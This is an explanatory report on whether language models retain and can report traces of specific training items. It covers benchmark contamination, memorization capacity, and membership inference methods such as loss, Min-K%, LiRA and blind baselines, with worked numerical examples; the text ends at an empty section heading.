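# Can Language Models Tell When They Recognize an Item from Training?

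## What it means for a model to have seen, remembered and recognized an item

A large language model is a neural network that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by choosing from those probabilities one token at a time. Developers train these models on trillions of tokens, many of them from the web, so a question put to the finished model may already have been in its training data. This report uses *item* for any text whose presence in the training data is in doubt, such as a benchmark question, a passage from a novel or a code patch. Researchers can test for an item without relying on the model's own report, or they can ask the model. Whether its answer is credible depends on what training leaves behind in the model.

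The most common reason to care whether a model has seen an item is its effect on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for comparing models. If the training data contains test items or their answers, which is called *contamination*, a model can score well from memory rather than skill. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4 as an example. OpenAI reported strong results for it on programming problems from the site Codeforces and said there was no contamination, but it later emerged that the model solved all of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. In the paper's 2024 survey of 30 models, only 9 came with enough information for outsiders to judge the overlap between training and test data.

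People also ask about exposure when they worry that a model could leak private records, or that a company trained it on their work without permission. In July 2026 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music collecting society, against Suno, whose model generates songs. Rath (2026) reported in *Klage der Gema* that Suno must pay damages. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court treated memorization inside the model as copying in its own right, because people can extract the originals. A British court had taken the opposite view in a case brought by the picture agency Getty.

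### Training changes weights and keeps no record

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. In each training step, the model reads a batch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to the token that comes next. Its *loss* on a text is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so a text that is easy to predict has a low loss. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 2.30) / 4, or about 1.15.

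The training algorithm then computes which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in that direction. If the shift raises the four probabilities to 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.15, the loss on that text falls to about 0.96. The step does not record a title, date or source, and the next batch changes the same weights again.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues tracked how a model learns and forgets new facts. They added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, to the training data as they continued training OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. After every training step, they measured the probability the model assigned to certain key phrases. This probability jumped soon after the model trained on a passage, then fell as it trained on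 other text. The model saw some passages ten times word for word, some ten times in different paraphrases, and some once. Identical repetition raised the probability more than paraphrase did, but the model also forgot those passages faster, and by the end of the run identical repetition had little advantage.

Storage capacity also limits how much a model can remember. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which offer nothing to learn except the strings themselves, and found in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that memorization levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range across such estimates at 2 to 4 bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold 3.6 gigabytes. If it were trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, which fill around 7 terabytes, that would be roughly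 a two-thousandth of the text. The extrapolation from small models is rough and text compresses well, but neither comes close to making up a factor of two thousand.

A record of the training data can exist outside the model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes one for the OLMo models, a searchable index of 3.2 billion documents that takes up 40 terabytes of disk and finds verbatim matches for a response within seconds. The search runs only after the model has written the response. A model can also be trained to name its sources. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) attached an identifier to each document in a corpus of invented biographies and taught the model to cite the identifiers for some of them. The model could then cite others reasonably well. The lack of a record therefore results from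 how models are usually trained, and a different training method could partly supply one.

A model trained in the usual way has no list of its training data to consult when someone asks about that data. Its answer has to come from the item's effect on the weights, from general knowledge of what such data tends to contain, or from how the text looks.

### What counts as having seen an item

MBPP is a benchmark of short Python exercises. Its item 297 asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list that contains other lists into a single plain one. The reference answer uses a stack and a variable with the slightly odd name `c_num`.

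An *exact copy* of this item is a training text that contains it word for word, apart from formatting. A *near copy* keeps most of the wording but changes some, for example by renaming a variable. A *semantic duplicate* has the same meaning in different words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports a semantic duplicate of item 297 in the training data of Olmo 3, a later OLMo model. The duplicate is a function that also flattens nested lists, but it calls itself where the reference answer uses a stack, and it shares almost no wording with the original.

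*Exposure* is the number of times an item, or a near copy of it, appeared in the training data. An item that appeared is a *member*, and one that did not is a *non-member*. Semantic duplicates do not count toward exposure, but they can affect scores substantially. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for every question in MBPP, and the standard filters they tried together removed less than 1 percent of these duplicates. They also trained models on rewritten questions from half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, at about the natural rate of duplicates. Scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. A model could therefore correctly report that it had not seen a test question, even if contamination had raised its score on that question.

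Items that all count as members of the training data can differ greatly in how often they appear there. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) treats membership as a dose, or amount of exposure, rather than a yes-or-no label. A sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in the main training corpus of OLMo 2 and about ten times in the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia, an older family of open models. These counts are lower bounds, because an exact search misses copies with a curly quotation mark or a moved line break. The missed copies can outnumber the exact ones. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a tenth of the sequences with 32 exact repetitions in the Pile also had more than 32 near copies.

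The usual rule counts a text as a member of the training data if it shares a run of *n* consecutive tokens with any training text, but *n* is hard to choose. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token sequences that a model could finish from their first halves, deleted every exact occurrence from the data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still finish up to 40 percent of the sequences. For each of these that the researchers examined, they found near copies still in the data. When they deleted every stretch of training text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a sequence, the figure fell to about 1 percent, and more of the remaining completions were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. But a five-token rule would count nearly all text as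 a member, because nearly all text shares a stock phrase with the training data. There is no natural cut-off for "seen", so researchers have to state which one they use.

### Recall, recognition and familiarity reports

*Recall* means producing an item's content from memory. Suppose a researcher gives a model the first lines of the reference answer to item 297, a list-flattening exercise the model was trained on. The model might continue with the rest, including `c_num`. Odd details like this provide most of the evidence for recall. A correct function with a different design would not be recall, because the exercise is routine enough to solve without memory. Morris and colleagues make the same point about arithmetic, noting that a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum before.

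The model may fail at this and still predict item 297 more easily than a new exercise of the same kind and difficulty. This is *recognition*, which means distinguishing an item seen in training from a comparable new one, whether or not the model can produce its content.

*Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (Orhan, 2023) measured both recognition and recall in 19 models trained on 600 sentences from recent blog posts, one to three times each. The recognition test paired each studied sentence with an unseen one and counted a success if the studied sentence had the lower loss. The recall test gave the model the first half of a studied sentence and compared its continuation with the second half. After one exposure, almost all the models did very well at recognition, even when the unseen sentence differed by only one synonym, but none came near perfect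 recall. Most needed three exposures to do so, and recall also faded faster than recognition under further training. These models had only just studied the sentences, under settings chosen to make memory as strong as possible. The gap between recognition and recall is therefore more useful than the scores themselves, which are a poor guide to how well a model remembers a sentence it saw once among trillions of tokens.

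A *familiarity report* is a model's own statement, or stated probability, that it met an item in training. Shown item 297, a model might write that this looks like an MBPP question and that it has probably seen it. The statement would be true, but perhaps by luck, because MBPP questions have a recognizable style and a question written in that style after training might get the same reply. A *blind baseline*, which is a classifier that guesses from the text alone whether an item was in the training data, can use the same cue. If a model's reports are no more accurate than a blind baseline, they give no reason to think that the model is relying on memory.

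There is a further gap between recognition and report. In Orhan's test the experimenter's code compared the losses. Nothing in the procedure required the model to have any use of the difference, let alone to mention it. Judging a familiarity report therefore involves three questions:

1. Is there a trace of exposure, some lasting difference in how the model handles this item and comparable non-members?
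2. Can the model use the trace, so that it affects what the model writes when the subject is its own training?
3. Does the model report it truthfully, saying yes to members and no to non-members?

*From Representation to Readout* (2026) tested whether a model's internal activations carry information about which items were in its training data. It trained *probes*, simple classifiers, on those activations and found that they could separate members (items in the training data) from non-members in two open models. For one of the two, the members were older than the non-members, so a probe might partly have been picking up on dates. The study therefore compared its probes with a blind baseline, which has no access to the model. Even a clean result would show only that a researcher can extract the information from the activations. The model might not use it when answering. Or it might use it to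 solve the exercise but, after later training on stock denials, still say that it cannot know what was in its training data.

### Scoring a guess about membership

To answer any of these questions, researchers need items whose status they know and a way to score guesses about them. *Membership inference* is the general name for deciding from a model's behavior or internals whether an item was in its training data. Most tests give each item a number, with higher meaning more likely a member. The number may come from the loss, or it may be the percentage that the model states when asked. Here are invented scores for ten items:

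| Status | Scores |
|---|---|
| Members | 80, 75, 70, 65, 30 |
| Non-members | 85, 50, 40, 25, 20 |

The *AUC* is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member. Here the member scores higher in 18 of the 25 possible pairs of a member and a non-member, so the AUC is 18/25, or 0.72. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

Using the scores to classify items requires a threshold. Labeling every item that scores above 60 a member correctly identifies four of the five members but wrongly includes one of the five non-members. The *false positive rate*, the share of non-members wrongly labeled members, is then 20 percent. Reducing it to zero requires raising the threshold above 85, where the test identifies no members. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argued for judging tests at very low false positive rates, such as 0.1 percent, because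 a test can perform well on average and still be unable to identify any particular member reliably.

The two measures can differ widely in practice. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran a late stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, randomly choosing which document from each matched pair to add to the data. They then compared the new model with the official one, which had trained on the same data except for the insertions. For documents inserted once, the AUC was 0.767, but at a false positive rate of 1 percent the test identified only 3.8 percent of members. The test also required a comparison model that no outsider would have. The loss alone gave an AUC of 0.519.

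The reliability of a positive result also depends on how common members are. If 200 of 100,000 documents were members, a test with those rates would flag about 8 members and about 1,000 non-members, so more than 99 percent of its positive results would be false. If half the documents were members, 79 percent of its positive results would be correct. The same arithmetic applies when the test is to ask a model whether it recognizes an item, so a yes is weak evidence until someone has measured how often that model also answers yes for comparable items that were not in its training data.

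## How membership tests read exposure from a model's predictions

Most membership tests rely on the fact that training on an item lowers the model's loss on it. But loss also depends on how predictable the text is. For example, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives a high probability to the numbers from 1 to 100 in order, and any competent language model would do the same, whatever pages it trained on. Most of the tests below differ mainly in how they try to separate exposure from predictability.

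### Shadow models and the loss test

Membership inference on machine learning models began with classifiers, which sort records into categories, rather than with language models. A classifier returns a probability for each category, and it often behaves differently on records from its training data. To learn what the difference looks like, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, built *shadow models*. These imitate the target model, but the researchers choose their training data and so know which records are members. The method has four steps:

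1. Train several shadow models on data similar to the target's, holding some records back from each.
2. Run members and non-members through each shadow model and label the outputs "in" or "out".
3. Train another classifier, the attack model, to tell "in" outputs from "out" outputs.
4. Give the target model the record in question and pass its output to the attack model, which returns a probability of membership.

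A membership test can work from the target model's predictions alone. Shokri and colleagues tried this on classifiers they had trained on retail purchase records through Google's and Amazon's commercial services. The test's median accuracy was 94 percent for Google and 74 percent for Amazon. They were concerned about privacy. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the data reveals that person's diagnosis.

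Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, got nearly the same performance from a much simpler test, with no shadow models to train. Their *loss test* computes the model's loss on the item and labels the item a member if the loss is below a threshold. For a text x of N tokens,

loss(x) = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss and ranks texts in the same order.

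Yeom and colleagues also worked out that such a test's success should depend on overfitting, the gap between a model's average loss on new data and its average loss on its training data. Without a gap, members and non-members have the same loss on average. A language model is typically trained on a given text only once or a few times among trillions of tokens, so its gap is small. But Yeom and colleagues showed that overfitting is not strictly necessary for membership to leak, because a malicious training algorithm could hide exact membership information in the behavior of a model that hardly overfits.

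The main weakness of the loss test is that it applies one threshold to every text. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* shows this with an image classifier trained on half of a dataset. Among the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss, only 48 percent were members, slightly below the 50 percent in the whole dataset. The 1 percent with the highest loss were all non-members. Loss was therefore useful for identifying non-members but almost useless for identifying members. This asymmetry is probably weaker in language models, which fit their training data much less closely than that classifier did, but they too can assign a low loss to easy texts they were not trained on.

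### Calibrating the loss

One remedy is to compare the loss with another measure of how predictable the text is. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) needed such a measure to find memorized passages among 200,000 that GPT-2 had generated. Ranking the passages by perplexity put many worthless ones near the top, often a single phrase repeated over and over.

Repetition is easy to detect with an ordinary compression program such as zlib, which shrinks repetitive text to almost nothing. The zlib test divides the loss by the compressed size:

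zlib score = loss(x) / (compressed size of x in bits)

A low score suggests membership. Suppose two passages of equal length both have a loss of 0.5. One repeats a phrase and compresses to 400 bits, and the other is a list of contact details that compresses to 4,000 bits. Dividing loss by compressed size gives scores of 0.00125 and 0.000125, so the contact details rank as much more likely to come from the training data. This makes sense because a model has little way to predict a phone number it hasn't seen.

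Compression detects repeated strings and not much else. A stock sentence from a cover letter may contain no repetition and still be easy for any language model. To correct for that kind of predictability, the comparison has to come from another language model, called a *reference model*:

reference score = loss(x, target model) / loss(x, reference model)

Some versions subtract the two losses instead of dividing them. If the target's loss is 1.0 and the reference model's is 1.1, the text is easy. If the reference model's loss is instead 2.5, the target has some advantage on this text, and exposure is one possible explanation.

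Another explanation is that the target is a better model or trained on more text of this kind. The ratio can also hide exposure, because both losses fall if the reference model trained on the item too. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* used smaller versions of GPT-2 as reference models, even though they had trained on the same data, on the conjecture that they had less capacity to memorize rare texts. The choice of reference model matters a good deal in practice. *Min-K%++* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the published scores for this test on one common benchmark came from trying eight reference models and keeping the best.

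Calibration made a large difference in the GPT-2 experiment. The researchers inspected 100 top-ranked passages for each method and found that 9 were memorized when ranked by perplexity and 59 when ranked by zlib score. GPT-2 had generated these passages without a prompt, so nearly all of them had a low loss, and perplexity did little to separate the memorized ones from the rest.

An altered copy of the item can also serve as the reference. The lowercase test compares the model's loss on the original with its loss on a lowercase copy, because removing the capitals should raise the loss more for a memorized headline than for a new one. The neighbor test replaces a few words with plausible alternatives and compares the original's loss with the average loss of the altered copies. Both tests control for topic and style, which barely change between the original and the copies.

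### Min-K% and the least likely tokens

The average in the loss test has a problem of its own. Most tokens in any fluent sentence are easy to predict from grammar and context, and they can drown out the few that could reveal memory. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a test called Min-K% Prob that ignores the easy tokens. Their hypothesis was that an unseen text usually contains a few outlier words with very low probabilities, and that a text from the training data is less likely to. The test takes the K percent of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their log-probabilities:

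Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), summed over the E least likely tokens

A high score, meaning one close to zero, suggests membership. Shi and colleagues tried several values of K on separate validation data and chose 20. When K is 100, the test is the loss test with the sign reversed.

Take a sentence of ten tokens, Sentence A, with these log-probabilities:

−0.2, −0.1, −3.0, −0.5, −0.3, −5.0, −0.4, −0.2, −0.1, −0.2

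They add up to −10.0, so the mean is −1.0 and the loss is 1.0. Twenty percent of ten tokens is two, and the two lowest values are −5.0 and −3.0, so the Min-20% score is −4.0. Sentence B is harder on average but has no outliers:

−1.6, −1.8, −1.5, −1.7, −1.6, −2.0, −1.4, −1.5, −1.3, −1.6

Its mean is −1.6 and its Min-20% score is −1.9. Suppose that earlier trials on known items led a researcher to label a text a member if its mean is above −1.5, or, with the other test, if its Min-20% score is above −3.0. Then the tests disagree about both sentences:

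| | Mean log-probability | Loss test | Min-20% score | Min-20% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | −1.0 | member | −4.0 | non-member |
| Sentence B | −1.6 | non-member | −1.9 | member |

Neither verdict on Sentence A is obviously right. It could be a new sentence with ordinary phrases around an unfamiliar name and an unexpected number, which is the case Min-K% was designed to detect. It could also have appeared once in training, where the model learned the phrasing but not the name. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) observes that Min-K% also tends to label unseen text as training data when the text consists of common words, because such text has no outliers whether or not the model was trained on it. The paper's test, DC-PDD, corrects for this using each token's frequency in a large collection of other text.

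Min-K%++ makes a different correction. It compares each token's probability with the model's other options at that position:

token score = (log p(xᵢ) − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average log-probability of every possible next token, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, and σ is the standard deviation with the same weights. The test then averages the lowest K percent of these scores, as before.

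Suppose a token has a probability of 0.2 in two contexts. In the first, it is the most likely token, and eight others have a probability of 0.1 each. In the second, one other token has a probability of 0.8. Min-K% treats the two cases identically because the token's log-probability is −1.61 in both. Min-K%++ subtracts the mean log-probability of the model's predicted distribution (μ) and divides by the standard deviation (σ). In the first context, μ is −2.16 and σ is 0.28, which gives a score of +2.0. In the second, μ is −0.50 and σ is 0.55, which gives −2.0.

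Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this correction. They argue that training a model of continuous data tends to place training examples at or near local peaks of probability, where a small change to an example makes it less likely. When they changed single pixels in an image generator's training images, the original values were at the peak in the examples they show. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts in this way, so the argument applies to text only by analogy. The correction also only partly solves the original problem. After "the United States of", "America" is by far the most probable next word, even in a sentence the model was never trained on.

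### Comparing models trained with and without the item

All these corrections estimate something indirectly: what the loss would have been if the model had never trained on the item. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* introduced, estimates it by training other models. The researcher trains many shadow models on random halves of a dataset, so that each item is in the training data of about half of them. For a given item, this yields one set of losses from models that trained on it and another from models that did not. The attack fits a normal curve to each set, then checks where the target model's loss falls on the two curves:

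Λ = p(loss | trained with the item) / p(loss | trained without it)

A ratio above 1 favors membership. (For classifiers, the original paper used a rescaled confidence, which fits a normal curve better than the loss does.) By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test between two hypotheses has a higher true positive rate at a given false positive rate than thresholding their likelihood ratio. That guarantee applies to the ratio for the whole trained model, which nobody can compute. LiRA reduces the model to a single number per item, so it is only a practical approximation of the best possible test.

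Sentences A and B show what the extra models add. Suppose that both normal curves have a standard deviation of 0.1 for each sentence. Models that never trained on A have an average loss of 1.0 on it, and models that did average 0.9. The target's loss is 1.0, so the ratio is about 0.6, which is slight evidence against membership. For B, the averages are 1.8 without training and 1.6 with it. The target's loss is 1.6, so the ratio is about 7.4. The target has a higher loss on B because B is harder to predict, but the evidence that it trained on B is much stronger because its loss is well below the average for models that did not.

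This version, called online LiRA, requires training new models for every new batch of items. The offline version uses only models that did not train on the item and measures how unusual the target's loss would be among them. The target's loss on A equals the average loss of these models, while its loss on B is two standard deviations below their average. A loss that low would occur by chance about 2.3 percent of the time.

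Applying LiRA to language models takes a lot of compute because it requires training many comparison models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models with 10 million to 1 billion weights each. They used 128 of them for most attacks because doubling the number to 256 barely helped. Even then, the AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. Banaei and colleagues' test on OLMo 2 used the same idea with a single comparison model.

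LiRA removes the effect of an item's difficulty, but it cannot detect membership if training left no signal in the model's predictions. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success depends strongly on the ratio of a model's loss on test data to its loss on training data. This ratio measures the overfitting that Yeom and colleagues had identified nine years earlier.

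### Scoring single tokens

Two recent refinements work at the level of individual tokens. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, started from an earlier attack called RMIA, which needs far fewer reference models than LiRA. RMIA measures how much more probable the target model makes an item than reference models do, then counts how many comparison texts show a smaller increase. For language models, Tao and Shokri dropped the comparison texts and used the rest of the vocabulary in their place. At each position, the score is

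log (p_target(x) / p_ref(x)) + Σ p_ref(z) × log (p_ref(z) / p_target(z))

where x is the actual token, z runs over the vocabulary, and p_ref is the average probability across the reference models. The first term is the target's advantage on the actual token. The second measures how far the target's whole prediction at that position has moved from the reference models' prediction.

For example, MBPP item 297 is a list-flattening exercise whose reference answer uses the odd variable name `c_num`. Suppose that where the name first appears, the reference models give it an average probability of 0.05 and the target model gives it 0.20. The first term of the score is log 4, or 1.39. If the remaining probability all goes to one alternative, the second term adds 0.09, for a score of 1.48. On a routine token such as `return`, where the models agree, the score is close to zero. If the answer had 50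 tokens and only this one stood out, the average score would be 0.03, and a test on the whole text might well miss the difference.

Tao and Shokri wanted this detail for privacy reasons. In one of their experiments, the memorized words in the two sequences ranked as most memorized were mainly common ones, not the personal details that would worry an auditor. The detail also lets researchers see which words are evidence that a model has met an item. A single token is still weak evidence, since the target may have trained on other code that uses the same name. Researchers also disagree about which kind of attack works best. Hayes and colleagues found LiRA more effective than RMIA on language models. Tao and Shokri reply that this comparison used a version of RMIA that differed from the original, and that RMIA does better when there are few reference models.

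The free-energy score requires no reference model. It comes from Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, and it is aimed at new texts that happen to be easy to predict. At each position it subtracts a multiple of the prediction's *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates on a few:

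token score = −log p(xᵢ) − λ × entropy

A low score suggests membership. With λ at 0.5, the token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.53 in the open context and 1.36 in the closed one. A fairly good prediction is thus stronger evidence of exposure where many continuations were possible than where the next word was obvious. The name "free energy" comes from physics, where it means energy minus temperature times entropy, but the score shares only the algebraic form.

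The free-energy formula borrows from physics but is similar to Min-K%++. In Min-K%++, μ is the negative entropy, so when λ is 1, a token's free-energy score is the numerator of its Min-K%++ score with the sign reversed. Ke and colleagues do not divide by σ, though, and they leave λ adjustable and average over the first occurrence of each token in the text instead of the least likely K percent. They skip repeats because a word that has already appeared in the passage is easier to predict the next time, whether or not the model saw the passage in training.

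They also prove when the subtraction should help. If members and non-members have the same average entropy, subtracting it leaves the average gap between them unchanged. If loss and entropy also tend to rise and fall together, a suitable λ removes some of the random variation around that gap. The assumption of equal entropy is questionable, because the paper's plots show that members' loss and entropy both fall as exposure grows. In that case, the subtraction removes part of the signal along with the noise. An appendix covers this more general case and gives a different range of λ for which the subtraction still helps.

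### What each test needs

The tests require different kinds of access, and this decides which of them an outsider can run:

| Test | Needed from the target model | Needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, Min-K% | Probability of each token in the item | Nothing |
| zlib | Probability of each token in the item | A compression program |
| Reference model | Probability of each token in the item | A second model's loss on the item |
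| Min-K%++, free-energy | Probability of every token in the vocabulary, at each position | Nothing |
| Token-level InfoRMIA | Probability of every token in the vocabulary, at each position | At least one reference model with the same vocabulary |
| LiRA | Loss on the item | Dozens or hundreds of models trained on known data |

Every test also needs some known members and non-members to set its threshold. The simple tests take little compute. In *Fast-MIA* (Takahashi and Ishihara, 2025), running a set of short texts through a model with 30 billion weights took 12 seconds, and the loss, zlib and Min-K% tests all used the resulting probabilities.

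Many commercial models return only text, so Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, estimate word probabilities by sampling. They give the model the beginning of the item, ask for the next word 100 times, and count how often the right word comes back, so 20 matches suggest a probability of about 0.2. They then add the correct word and move on to the next position. Their main version gives partial credit for words with a similar meaning. It also repeats the process with known non-members placed in front of the item, because this tends to lower the scores of members more than those of non-members. The method needs many queries, so on commercial models they cut the samples to 10 per word to save money.

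In all of these tests, as in Orhan's recognition test, a program outside the model makes the comparison. Several also use information the model does not have, such as a compressed file size or the losses of 128 other models. A test can therefore separate members from non-members even if the model does no better than guessing when asked about the same items.

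## How strong a trace exposure leaves

The first membership tests on large language models seemed to work well. Min-K% had an AUC of 0.74 on WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, and 0.88 on a set of book excerpts. The researchers did not know exactly what the models had trained on, so they assumed that older texts were members and texts from after the end of training were non-members. Later studies, mostly on open models with published training data, have found a much weaker trace for most single items.

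### Random splits and blind baselines

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) ran five tests (loss, zlib, reference-model, neighbor and Min-K%) on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. Pythia's training corpus, the Pile, has a held-out portion, so the texts the models had trained on and those they hadn't could come from the same sources and period. No test had an AUC above 0.6 on any kind of text except GitHub code, where the best score was 0.72. On the largest model, the loss test scored 0.516 on Wikipedia and 0.506 on medical papers.

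When the Wikipedia non-members were replaced with articles from August 2023 or later, more than three years after the members, the reference-model test's score rose from 0.579 to 0.796. The model was the same, and so was its memory of the training data, so the increase must have come from the change of non-members.

To measure this problem, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trained a blind baseline, a classifier that only counts words. On WikiMIA its AUC was 0.99, compared with 0.74 for Min-K%, and the most useful words were years such as 2014 and 2023. Another dataset used Project Gutenberg books, with members and non-members matched by publication year. The classifier still scored 0.997 because the site's standard text at the beginning and end of each book had changed over time. Removing the first and last tenth of every book only lowered the score to 0.89. Das, Zhang and Tramèr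 (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, independently reached the same conclusion and warned against relying on membership inference tests to detect copyright violations.

The blind baseline also accounts for most of the high scores in Duan and colleagues' results. They had removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. On the GitHub code that remained, the word-counting classifier scored 0.68, about the same as the membership tests. A stricter filter raised the loss test's score on medical papers from 0.506 to 0.780, but Meeus and colleagues got 0.783 on the strictly filtered papers without querying a model. The filter had left non-members that were unlike ordinary medical papers, as Duan and colleagues had warned it might.

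Another way to get comparable groups is to use the order of training. *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (Kim, Li et al., 2024) used texts from early in an OLMo model's training as members and texts the model had not yet been trained on as non-members. When the two groups were nearly identical in content, both existing tests and the paper's new test performed poorly.

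Duan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak results. One is the amount of training data. When they tested Pythia at successive points in its training, always on items from the most recent steps, the AUC rose early and then fell as the model trained on more text. Another is that developers usually train on most texts only about once. In a family of models that had trained on the same data several times, the AUC increased with the number of passes.

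A model may also have trained on most of the phrases in an item that officially counts as unseen. The average Wikipedia non-member shared about a third of its seven-word sequences with the training data, and the average GitHub non-member shared 77 percent. Small edits cause the opposite problem. Duan and colleagues replaced one token of each member with a random one. The reference-model test, at a threshold that flagged 10 percent of real non-members, flagged fewer than 1 percent of the edited members. A person who had read the original would probably still say they had seen the text before.

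### Counting the copies

Nik Khah asked how many times a sentence must appear in the training data before the loss shows a trace of it. He counted occurrences with infini-gram, a public index that gives the exact number of times a sequence of tokens occurs in the main training corpora of OLMo 2 and Pythia. He collected 747 sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six novels, including *Moby Dick* and *Dracula*. He avoided famous opening lines because the loss test had done so well on them in an earlier attempt that there was little room to measure anything else.

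The two corpora contain these sentences in very different proportions, which made it possible to vary exposure without changing the sentence:

1. Compute the loss of a sentence under an OLMo 2 model and under a Pythia model of similar size, and subtract one from the other.
2. Look up the number of copies in each corpus, and subtract the logarithms of the two counts.
3. Check whether sentences with relatively more copies in OLMo's corpus have a relatively lower loss under OLMo 2.

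Both models are given the same sentence, so its difficulty mostly cancels out. But OLMo 2 might still predict Melville better than Pythia does for reasons unrelated to copies, such as more nineteenth-century prose in its training data. Nik Khah therefore compared each sentence only with others from the same book.

The rank correlation was −0.084 for the pair of models with about 7 billion weights, where −1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none. When Nik Khah shuffled the losses within each book, a correlation that strong appeared only 1.6 percent of the time, so the trace is probably real, but it explains less than 1 percent of the variation in the loss differences. For the pair with about 13 billion weights, the correlation was −0.065, which could more easily be chance. Comparing whole books instead of sentences gave −0.94 for the smaller pair, but from only six books. The whole-book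 correlation weakened to −0.49 for the larger pair, although memorization normally grows with model size. Nik Khah suspects that most of the whole-book correlation reflects how easily each model family predicts particular authors' text.

He also ran the ordinary loss test on the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights. Most of the non-members were members with one word changed, and he checked that the edited versions did not appear in the corpus. The AUC was 0.60. It did not increase with the number of copies, and was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999. For twelve famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, it was 0.83.

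Even the 0.60 is probably too high as a measure of memory, because changing a word usually makes a sentence slightly worse. Jane Austen wrote "quite a week", and changing it to "rather a week" raises the loss whether or not a model was trained on the novel. The original had the lower loss in more than 90 percent of the pairs, typically by about 0.4 per token. If this gap came from memory, it should have grown with the number of copies, but in the two smaller OLMo 2 models it was about the same for sentences with one copy and sentences with a hundred. A test that compared each sentence with its own edit would score above 0.9 here, but it would mostly measure how well the sentences were written. The non-members also included 13 unedited sentences from the novels with no exact copy in the corpus, and the model's median loss was lower on these than on the members. The sample is small, but it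 also suggests that the 0.60 partly reflects the editing.

The gap between a famous line and its edited version grew with model size, from 0.55 in the smallest OLMo 2 model to 0.79 in the middle one and 0.93 in the largest. It grew less for ordinary sentences, so memory is a better explanation than word choice. But the AUC for famous lines also depends on the non-members. When Nik Khah used modern sentences written for the study as non-members instead of the edited lines, the AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.94, with the same model and the same twelve members.

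Nik Khah finds that loss is strong evidence only for sentences with roughly a thousand copies or more, which tend to be famous everywhere. All twelve famous lines were common in both corpora, so comparing model families cannot separate the effect of exposure from that of whatever else makes a line famous. Less famous sentences allow that comparison, but they leave only a faint trace.

Some of these numbers are uncertain. With only twelve famous lines, the 95 percent interval around 0.83 runs from 0.65 to 0.98. The counts miss near copies and leave out a final stage of OLMo 2's training. Errors in the counts tend to weaken a correlation, so the true relationship could be somewhat stronger than −0.084. The larger models ran at reduced numerical precision, which could also hide an effect. In the largest OLMo 2 model, the gap between originals and edits increased with the number of copies when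 the famous and ordinary sentences were pooled. Nik Khah treats this as a first sign that bigger models could break the pincer.

### Longer items and stronger tests

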